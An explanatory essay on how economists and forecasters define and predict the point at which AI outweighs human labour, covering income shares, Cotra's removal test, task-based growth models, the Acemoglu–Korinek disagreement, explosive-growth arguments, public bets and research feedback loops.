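# Forecasting When AI Will Outweigh Human Labour in the Economy, and Checking Such Forecasts

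## What would it mean for AI to matter more than people in the economy?

Forecasters disagree about when artificial intelligence will contribute more to the economy than human workers do. Some expect this within ten years, while others think it is half a century away or may never happen. They disagree partly about the technology and partly because "contribute more" can refer to the income AI earns, the output that would be lost without it, the jobs it can do, the growth it causes, or its ability to keep going without people. An economy could pass one of these marks decades before another.

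### Agents, output and income

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions. A chatbot assistant answers a request and stops, and a person then judges the answer and decides what to do next. An agent takes over some of that work, and the less human direction it needs, the more autonomous it is. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a writer at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, tested AI on their own work. One task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The writer gave a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole task by the end of 2026 and 50% by mid-2028, but still did not expect to lose the job by early 2029. Most jobs combine many tasks, so a system that can finish one of them unaided is still far from being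 an autonomous worker.

Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces, usually measured by gross domestic product (GDP). "Real" output is adjusted for inflation. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that US businesses outside farming raised output at an annual rate of 3.7% in that quarter while hours rose 0.1%, so productivity grew 3.6%.

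Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not account for. Its growth is a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital share × capital growth) − (labour share × labour growth)

Suppose output grows 3%, capital 4% and labour 1%, with a capital share of 40% and a labour share of 60%. Capital accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth and labour for 0.6, and the remaining 0.8 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP). AI can add to capital through new chips and data centres, and it can raise TFP through better ways of organising work around them.

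The two weights in that formula are also the standard measures of how income is divided. The labour share is the fraction that goes to workers, including benefits, pensions and employers' social insurance payments as well as wages. The capital share goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. *Why are workers feeling so stressed?* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, puts the US labour share between about 62% and 65% for most of the period from the Second World War to 2000. The Tribune's report puts it at 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier published 52.8% for the previous quarter, in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, so the new figure can be a record low only if the agency has revised the old one upward. Differences of a few tenths of a point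 between the most recent figures mean little.

### Five meanings of the claim

On the income reading, AI outweighs people when the owners of AI systems receive more for the systems' services than all workers receive in pay. The ordinary national accounts don't report this AI income separately. A falling labour share is a poor substitute measure, because the income that doesn't go to workers is split among many other recipients. Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History* cites estimates that depreciation, the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, takes nearly 17 cents of each dollar of gross income and taxes about another 10. If taxes take a tenth, AI income can exceed labour income only once the labour share is below about 45%, and even that assumes AI owners receive all the remaining income, including shop rents. The timing of the decline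 is also evidence against attributing it to AI agents. The chart in Phillips (2026), *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows the share mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010, well before useful agents existed.

The removal test compares how much output would fall if all AI were removed with how much it would fall if all human workers were removed, regardless of income. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, describes the test in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. She applies it sector by sector and names three thresholds. At "adequacy", AI would still produce something without people, however little. At "parity", removing AI would reduce output more than removing people. At "supremacy", removing people would increase output, as has happened in chess, where a computer now plays better without a human partner.

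Cotra gives the example of farming. Without tractors and other machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Without people they would fall by 100%, because the machines would stand idle. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because each input makes the other useful. Cotra holds that the loss from removing people is still total in every major sector. No loss can be bigger than that, so AI cannot reach parity anywhere until it has reached adequacy.

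Nobody can run this experiment on a real economy, and Cotra expects even adequacy in AI research to be hard to spot, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. The test also needs a baseline. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares losing all the people in a field with going back to the AI of 2020, and allows a short period for repurposing robots and factories. It gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production, which covers chips, factories, power plants and everything else AI runs on. Its own medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though the later date is for a broader milestone that includes winning wars. None of these dates is for the whole economy, which also includes schools, hospitals and restaurants.

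Full automation of labour means that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than human workers. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal list several weaker definitions in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, including a system that could do whatever a remote employee does (mental work only) and investor Vinod Khosla's threshold of 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs. If jobs were all the same size, Khosla's threshold would equal 64% of work. The three economists point out that any such percentage is flawed because the list of human tasks changes as machines take over parts of it. Machines have probably taken over more than 80% of what people did for a living in 1800, and people found other work. A usable measure therefore has to fix its list of tasks at a stated date and compare costs as well as ability.

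A growth threshold is much easier to check. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a threshold of 30% annual growth in real output, roughly ten times the industrial-age average. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also examines a roughly tenfold acceleration. Official statistics would show whether growth had reached 30%, but not whether AI had caused it. By comparison, US output per hour rose only 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

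The last meaning does not involve a comparison with people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, describes a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they depend on, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI would already have to be deployed in the work that sustains it. If people still built and repaired the power plants, even AI systems capable of doing so might fail before they could make the robots they needed. Cotra considers this dependence on deployment a merit of the definition because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as soon as they can. She thinks such a population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten, by early 2036.

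Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the two forecasts differ mostly because of robots. Cotra thinks humanoid robots, which manufacturers already make by the thousand, are of little use today mainly because of poor control software, which AI can improve. Lee points to robot hands that lack a human sense of touch, to batteries and to the cost of repairs. He recalls thinking six years earlier that Starship's pavement delivery robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Even with a fully capable prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to build the hundred million or more cheap, durable robots required.

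They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that know-how because it is profitable, or that more capable systems will work it out by trial and error. She proposes tracking how many people's labour the existing AI population still requires, which she guesses is tens of millions today. A proper count would show change long before it reached zero, unlike a yes-or-no milestone.

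### How the meanings come apart

In agriculture, machines already do nearly all of the physical work, but the whole sector earns very little of the national income. The economist Ben Jones, in a review that *On not feeling the AGI* quotes, describes an Illinois farmer who in 2018 harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. Such machines made corn cheap, and farming shrank from about half of GDP to a couple of per cent.

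The same could happen with AI. Suppose an economy has 100 equally necessary tasks. AI does 90 of them, and competition between suppliers has pushed the price of each down to 1. People do the other 10 and earn 100 for each. AI then receives 90 and people receive 1,000, so AI performs 90% of the tasks for about 8% of the income. Every product needs all 100 tasks, so output would fall to zero without people, and to almost zero without AI if nobody could do its 90 tasks by hand. The removal test therefore rates AI and people about equally, even though AI has a much larger share of the tasks and a much smaller share of the income. The result depends on how easily one input can replace the other, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution.

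Economic growth can also run ahead of automation or lag behind it. In the economic model behind Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%, so the growth threshold falls well before full automation. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Whether AI can sustain itself is a separate question from both growth and its share of income. A small self-sustaining AI industry could exist in a country where people still earned most of the income. AI could also take most of the income while still relying on a few thousand electricians.

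Cotra warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the number of years in their median forecast. Adding three years doubles a three-year forecast but barely changes a forty-year one. Her own medians for parity show a smaller effect. Counted from spring 2026, she puts parity a little under four years away in AI research and a little over six in AI production. The spread can be far wider among academics. *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, notes that a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047 or 2116 depending on the definition. Cotra also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, about a panel whose members expected artificial general intelligence within five years. The moderator had defined this as AI able to do everything the best human experts can. The panellists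 also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the following ten years. When Cotra pressed them, they backed away from the definition.

### Levels and growth rates

Growth rates are hard to picture, and small differences between them compound into large differences in output. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. If output rises by a factor of *M* over *T* years, the yearly growth rate is *M*^(1/*T*) − 1. Doubling in 15 years takes 2^(1/15) − 1, or 4.7% a year, and a tenfold rise takes 10^(1/15) − 1, or 16.6% a year.

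| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

A late start raises the growth rate required. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling the economy by year 15 takes 6.1% growth in each of the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise takes 24.7%. Moll and Imas think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline for a world with very capable AI, and even that would be more than twice the recent American pace. Growth of 30% a year for a generation would make the economy thousands of times its present size. That may be possible, but predicting it is a claim about physical quantities of goods and services as much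 as about software.

### Dates as probabilities

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will be reached. It is most informative as a probability distribution over dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. An interval gives a range of dates and the probability that the event falls within it; an 80% interval usually leaves 10% on either side. The median alone leaves out a lot, as Lee's answers on self-sufficient AI show. His 80% interval begins more than 20 years out and has no definite end, because he gives at least a 10% chance that it will never happen.

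Subtracting one median date from another is also a risky way to estimate the time between two milestones. The Redwood Research author's median dates for parity in AI research and for a later milestone, AI that outperforms top human experts at remote work, are about 3.5 years apart. But the author's median for the wait between them is around 1.75 years, if the earlier milestone comes before 2035. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and the later date includes the possible delays from every step.

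Resolution means settling a forecast question by a rule fixed in advance. Moll and Imas have a public bet that growth in US real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet specifies the country, measure, threshold and deadline, so a single year above 15% would settle it early, and otherwise the statistics for 2033 will. However, it tests only the growth meaning, so Moll and Imas could win even if machines had come to do most of the work in the US.

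We can grade a forecaster once enough questions have resolved. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events given 80% happen. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight happen. The eight contribute (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 each and the other two contribute (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 each, for an average of 0.16. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and answering 100% every time would score 0.20, because each of the two misses contributes 1. The 80% forecaster was perfectly calibrated but did not distinguish the events that would happen from those that would not. A forecaster who gave 100% to the eight events that happened and 0% to the other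 two would score 0.

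## Under what conditions would machines replace human labour as the main source of output?

Economists approach this question with a production function, a formula for how much an economy can produce with given amounts of machines and labour. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that labour has been the limiting factor since the Industrial Revolution. Business people often complain that they could produce more if they could find more workers. AI could lift that limit, depending on how well machines can substitute for people and whether any essential work remains that only people can do.

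### One kind of machine and one kind of worker

The production function with constant elasticity of substitution is

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is the quantity of machines (including software) and L is human labour. The number a sets the weight of machines in production, and r sets the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − r). An elasticity of 2 means that when machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers, firms use about 2% more machines per worker, so spending on machines rises relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, firms use about 0.5% more machines per worker, so spending on machines falls relative to wages.

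Suppose a is 0.4 and the economy starts with one unit of each input. Output is then 1, and the owners of the machines receive 40% of it, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose the machines increase to 100 units while the workforce stays the same. With elasticity 2, r is 0.5, so the machines' term in the formula rises to 0.4 × √100 = 4, while the workers' term stays at 0.6. Output is 4.6² = 21.2, and the owners receive 4/4.6 of it, or 87%. With elasticity 0.5, r is −1, so the machines' term falls to 0.4/100 = 0.004. Output is 1/0.604 = 1.66, and the owners receive 0.004/0.604 of it, or 0.7%.

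| Elasticity | Output (starts at 1) | Capital share (starts at 40%) | Total pay of workers (starts at 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.7% | 1.64 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 40% | 3.8 |
| 2 | 21.2 | 87% | 2.8 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 40.6 | 98.5% | 0.6 |

With elasticity 2, machines' share of income exceeds workers' once there are more than 2.25 units of machines for each unit of labour. With elasticity 0.5, adding machines never produces this result, because each new machine lowers machines' share, and output per unit of labour cannot exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67. Workers' pay can rise even as their share of income falls. At elasticity 2, their share drops from 60% to 13%, but their pay more than quadruples because each of them works with far more equipment. Pay stays flat only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers, because adding machines then doesn't make workers more productive.

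Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in real economies tend to be low. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Young of about 0.4 to 0.5. If that number held for AI, abundant machines would raise workers' share of income. But it describes how firms combined machines and workers with the technology they had. AI might change which jobs machines can do, and the formula doesn't account for that.

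### Output made of many tasks

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, both at Stanford, use a task model, in which output depends on many tasks that either a machine or a person can do. Machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, so firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is low (Jones and Tonetti use 0.3), so doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another. They call the scarce tasks "weak links". If a restaurant's bookkeeping became free and instant, the restaurant would still serve about as many meals as its cooks could prepare.

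Progress in such an economy affects the capital share in two opposite ways. When machines take over a new task, income moves from workers to machine owners. The owners' share shrinks when machines get better at a task they already do, because the price of that task falls faster than its use grows. Jones and Tonetti credit Ben Jones and X. Liu with showing that the two effects can balance for a long time. Jones and Tonetti's US data seem to fit this pattern. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, while the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%.

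The second effect is closely related to Baumol's cost disease. Sectors where productivity is hard to raise, such as health care, education and government, take up a growing share of spending because everything else becomes cheaper. Spending shifts towards a bottleneck task for the same reason. The task has become no more productive, but people still need it and can't replace it with more of the cheap things. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computing. A desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what the computer should work on.

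Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share *s* of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity between tasks. Software is about 2% of US GDP, so with σ at 0.5 infinitely productive software would make the country about 2% richer. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, the gain is 18% with σ at 0.3 (unrounded, the formula gives nearly 19%). It is 50% with σ at 0.5, and output more than triples at 0.75. So the answer depends heavily on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI.

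The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, so everyone who used to do cognitive work stays idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, and the two groups had been the same size, labour in those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, the gain would then be about 48%. Not all of them would do the new work that well, so the true figure probably lies between the two estimates. More machines for the physical tasks would raise it further.

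Some historical evidence suggests that giving machines new tasks matters more than improving them at the tasks they already do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American business had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, its total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, or 57% lower under their most cautious elasticity. However, they measured automation by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one over the decades. If automation actually spread half as fast as ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster productivity grew for machines than for people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Their historical estimates and all projections based on them therefore depend on a measurement that other researchers have good reason to redo.

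### The last task

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Suppose they become infinitely good at 95% of tasks but can never do the remaining 5%. With σ at 0.3, output rises about 3.6-fold and then stops responding to better machines. After that, it grows only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In their simulations of this kind of economy, the capital share eventually falls to zero, so workers receive nearly all the income even though machines do nearly all the tasks.

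Removing the last human task changes the form of the economy. Output becomes simply B × K, the productivity of machines times their quantity. Machines make output, some of the output becomes new machines, and no shortage of workers slows the process. Growth is then

investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti's model starts with investment at 20% of GDP, depreciation at 5% a year and capital worth 2.5 years of output, which means 0.4 units of output a year for each unit of capital. Growth is therefore 0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3%. Under full automation, growth would still be 3% if each unit of capital produced the same 0.4 units, but 11% if it produced twice as much and 27% if it produced four times as much. Full automation removes the ceiling, and growth then depends on how much the machines produce and how much of that output their owners reinvest.

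This is why economists can agree on the theory while disagreeing about the next twenty years. Jones and Tonetti note that Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose 2019 paper brought the task approach to AI, warned of bottlenecks but also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Trammell and Korinek review the wider family of models in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), summarising those models in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, write that feedback between new machines and new ideas could make the growth rate keep rising.

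As long as some essential tasks need people, cheap machines raise the wages of the people who do them. Once a machine can do every task, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs for the same work. If a machine that rents for $2 an hour can replace a bookkeeper, a bookkeeper can earn at most $2 an hour, however rich the economy has become. Wages could therefore rise for decades and then drop steeply as machines become able to do the last of these tasks. The exception is work that customers insist on having a person do, however cheap the machine.

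In Jones and Tonetti's first simulation, machines improve as they have across American business. Growth per person rises slowly to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually take over the last task hardly affects growth for the next 75 years, so growth statistics would be almost no help in predicting whether they will. In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. This simulation starts at 4.2% growth in 2020, about twice the actual American trend, so its dates are too early to take literally.

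The results also changed between drafts, both of which Jones and Tonetti label preliminary. In January 2026 they put the gain by 2060 at 19%, and in their central case the feedback was strong enough to make growth explode eventually. Two months later they put the gain at 13%, and growth in the central case settles at 19% a year in the very distant future. Both drafts show a slow start, so that finding is more dependable than the long-run growth results.

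Many people who work on AI still find the weak-links argument unconvincing. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Charles Jones, keeps the model but changes its main input, the timing of automation. The post predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones allows for.

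### Acemoglu's 0.7% and Korinek's 18%

The lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate in economics. He multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving in that share. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that he limits AI's reach to 5% of output and gets a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The 5% and 0.71% figures imply an average cost saving of about 14%.

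Acemoglu's 5% comes from his distinction between easy and hard tasks. An easy task, such as working out a tax return, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, depend on context, and it can take a long time to find out whether someone did them well. Acemoglu thinks AI can at best imitate average human performance on hard tasks, and he expects workers it displaces from easy tasks to move into hard ones.

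Korinek treats the difficulty of tasks as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep moving up it as it improves, with no fixed barrier. AI Frontiers reports growth of up to 18% a year in scenarios he built with the economist Donghyun Suh. Karger and colleagues add that wages in such an economy collapse unless governments redistribute income. Korinek's highest figure adds 16 percentage points a year to ordinary growth of 2%, while Acemoglu's estimate adds 0.07, a ratio of more than 200. AI Frontiers puts the difference at 25-fold because it divides Korinek's yearly rate by Acemoglu's ten-year total. Over ten years, growth of 18% a year would multiply output by 5.2, compared with about 1.23 for 2% growth plus Acemoglu's gain.

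Changing Acemoglu's inputs shows where that difference comes from. If AI affects a third of the economy and still saves 14% on that work, the gain over ten years is 4.7%. If it affects 5% of the economy but makes that work free, the gain is 5%. Making a third of the economy free gives about 33%, or 2.9% a year, though multiplying is only a rough guide for savings that large. Even that is far below 18% a year. Growth that fast requires machines to take over nearly all work and their owners to keep turning output into more machines. If investment stays at 20% of output, the growth formula for a fully automated economy gives 18% growth only when each unit of capital produces 1.15 units of output a year, nearly three times today's ratio.

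Acemoglu and Korinek are mostly answering different questions. Acemoglu estimates how much a known kind of AI will save in the work it can already do or soon will, while Korinek asks what follows if AI can do everything. Acemoglu's estimate is sensitive to choices about the data. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Bunel kept his general approach but made different choices, and found a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times as much. Any 2024 estimate of what AI could do was also bound to become outdated quickly. His method holds up better than his assumption that AI reaches 5% of the economy, and anyone who thinks it now reaches a fifth can use that figure instead.

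### Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that AI would turn labour into something an economy can build. People take about twenty years to raise and train, so a country can't quickly produce more workers when demand rises. If AI can do human work, firms can add labour by buying chips. They base three separate arguments on this difference.

Doubling the machines and the workers should roughly double output, because the country could build a second copy of everything it has. A larger economy also produces more new ideas, and everyone can use an idea at once without wearing it out. So doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale. If the extra output is invested in more inputs, growth accelerates. For most of modern history, the supply of people has limited this feedback loop.

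Another argument for 30% growth requires no new ideas, only a very fast increase in the total workforce of humans and AI systems. By the growth formula, if investment is 20% of GDP and depreciation is 5%, this growth requires 1.75 units of output per unit of capital each year, more than four times today's 0.4. If owners reinvested 40% of GDP, the required ratio would be about twice today's. But computer chips lose value faster than buildings, and with depreciation at 25% and investment at 20%, the required ratio rises to 2.75. The argument works if AI workers earn back their cost within months, but fails if they cost about as much as they produce.

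Their remaining argument is that a one-time gain can cause a temporary burst that looks like explosive growth if it arrives quickly enough, even in an economy with permanent bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating 95% of tasks yields a 3.6-fold gain, which would average about 14% a year if it took ten years and 4.4% if it took thirty. A decade of double-digit growth is therefore consistent with the weak-links model.

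Most of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper examines objections, including regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. Karger and colleagues report that Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if people develop AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. This estimate is much more cautious than the models, which often produce explosive growth by default.

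A common objection concerns physical resources. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that even the average global growth rate of 3.5%, continued for another century, would make the economy some 30 times larger. He doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to support an economy of that size. At 30% a year, the economy would reach it in 13 years. Morris concludes that very profound changes would have to happen first, so his argument counts more against an early date than against the possibility. New mines and power stations take years to build, even if machines build them.

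In *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate in Asterisk, Besiroglu argues that acceleration is almost a historical norm, since growth sped up after the Neolithic Revolution and again after the Industrial Revolution. He adds that many countries have grown at double-digit rates while catching up with richer ones. His opponent warns that the further a model is taken from the circumstances it was built for, the more likely one of its simplifications is to matter. Catch-up growth does show that a society can build factories and move people into new work fast enough to grow 10% a year. But those countries could buy machines and copy methods that already existed elsewhere, which the world as a whole cannot do.

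### What Moll and Imas say double-digit growth requires

Moll and Imas accept that, in theory, a slightly extended version of the undergraduate growth model will produce a short-run explosion in growth from ordinary-looking numbers, because replacing labour with capital removes the usual diminishing returns. But they object that such models need five conditions to hold at once. Automation must be fast and economy-wide. Spending must stay high on what machines make. Someone must buy the output, and firms must invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy much of the gain. AI must also automate research and development, so that technology improves explosively.

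The Epoch AI model is the most direct reply on the breadth of automation. In it, automating 30% of tasks can be enough for growth above 20%. Jones and Tonetti's figure of 18% for a third of the economy is compatible with this, because it is a one-time gain with everything else held fixed, while Epoch AI simulates an economy over time. If the 18% gain arrived in a single year, growth that year would also be close to 20%, but spread over ten years it would add 1.7 percentage points a year. How quickly firms adopt AI therefore matters more than whether it reaches every job, which makes Moll and Imas's argument about speed stronger than their argument about coverage.

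Their condition about spending is harder to assess. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of the economy's parts, weighted by their shares of spending. If output of machine-made goods grows 50% a year, it adds 25 percentage points to GDP growth when those goods take half of all spending, but only 5 when they take a tenth. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and what they call relational goods. Imas explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that relational goods are goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, questioned whether people serving other people could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines can physically do anything a human can.

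Both could be right at different times. When machines become cheap, spending has usually moved towards what they cannot do, and Baumol's examples of health care and education fit that pattern. But much of the work in those sectors (records, scheduling, diagnosis, lesson plans) involves little that a patient or pupil would insist on getting from a person. The work they would insist on getting from a person might account for a large fraction of today's spending or quite a small one. Researchers could probably find out which by looking at what people pay for now when they have the choice.

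Demand for the output depends on who receives the income. Every dollar of output is someone's income, so the money to buy it exists. But if that income goes to a few machine owners who already have what they want, they must invest it or their sales will fall. Fast-growth models assume they invest it. That is plausible while new data centres and factories earn high returns, but less so if wages have collapsed and the factories have few customers left. Redistribution would support demand as well as reduce poverty, so politics directly affects the growth rate.

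Cyberattacks look like the weakest of the five obstacles. An economy that grew 15% and then lost 5% of its output to an attack would still be about 9% larger than a year before, and it could grow from there the following year. The damage would have to recur or keep getting worse to prevent double-digit growth altogether. Jones gives the best reason to take cyberattacks seriously, which is that breaking one link in a chain of essential tasks can reduce output by much more than that link's share of GDP. He mentions attacks on the financial system and on virology labs.

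Explosive technological progress is probably not strictly necessary. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument from a growing workforce doesn't require it, and neither does the temporary burst. Moll and Imas's own textbook example relies on building more machines without diminishing returns to capital. Automated research would make very high growth last longer and make the machines cheaper, but growth of 10% a year for a decade seems possible in theory without it. The other conditions also depend on each other. If automation is fast, investment in it will probably be high, so multiplying five separate probabilities would probably understate the chance that all five conditions hold.

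In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen publicly bet Moll and Andrew Ho that growth will reach 15% by 2033. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. Moll and Imas, who is not a party to the bet, presumably put the chance well below that, since they doubt even 10% growth. MacAskill's side would win even if the growth were a single burst, which needs fewer of the five conditions than a lasting acceleration.

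## What would make the change fast or slow?

How soon machines could do most of the work depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly firms put it to use. AI research may speed up as AI systems do more of it. Firms have usually been slower to put new technology to use, and took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors and computers.

### Feedback through research

Economists often describe research with the equation

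dA/dt = A^p × R^q

A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and R is research effort. In AI, A can stand for the efficiency of algorithms. If this efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. The exponent q is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent p shows how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that p is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors. As a result, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year, so steady growth needs more and more researchers.

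AI could supply more researchers. Suppose R grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. The equation becomes dA/dt = A^(p+q), and the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(p+q−1). If p + q is 1.2, each doubling of A takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, infinitely many doublings would take 7.7 years in total. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities become infinite at a finite date. Something outside the equation would have to stop the process before then. If p + q is 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, so the growth rate falls. If p + q is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant.

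A feedback loop is therefore not enough to produce acceleration. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a simple test, in which growth accelerates only if output doubles more than once when cumulative research inputs double.

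### Experiments, chips and physical trials

In the equation, research effort is a single input, but AI researchers also need chips to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. A thousand extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting for results. Physical research is slower still, because batteries have to go through their charging cycles and drug trials have to follow their patients, however quickly an AI can propose the next design.

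Some better algorithms don't help much until they run on bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite research estimating that training efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If that pattern is strong enough, capabilities will eventually stop rising after companies stop adding chips.

AI may also improve only part of the process. Suppose two steps in training a model each use half the computing, and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them. The total halves, and further progress then depends entirely on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI could become much better at work that is easy to check, such as coding, mathematics and optimising algorithms, without improving as much at the messier work that makes up most of the economy. AI research could then accelerate with little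 effect on GDP.

Another problem is that a single R lets quantity make up for quality. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that, under the usual assumption, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Its model tracks the share of research tasks AI can do separately from how much research AI produces per unit of computing on those tasks. Running more copies helps only with tasks AI can already do.

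### How strong is the loop now?

Cunningham, who works at METR, and his eight co-authors tried to measure whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their model, this happens when p + q is above 1. If technology (A) and research effort (R) both grow steadily, q/(1 − p) equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R. As long as p is below 1, this ratio is above 1 exactly when p + q is above 1. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, and that research staff and chips have also roughly tripled each year. That puts the ratio at about 1, the boundary between progress that fades and progress that accelerates.

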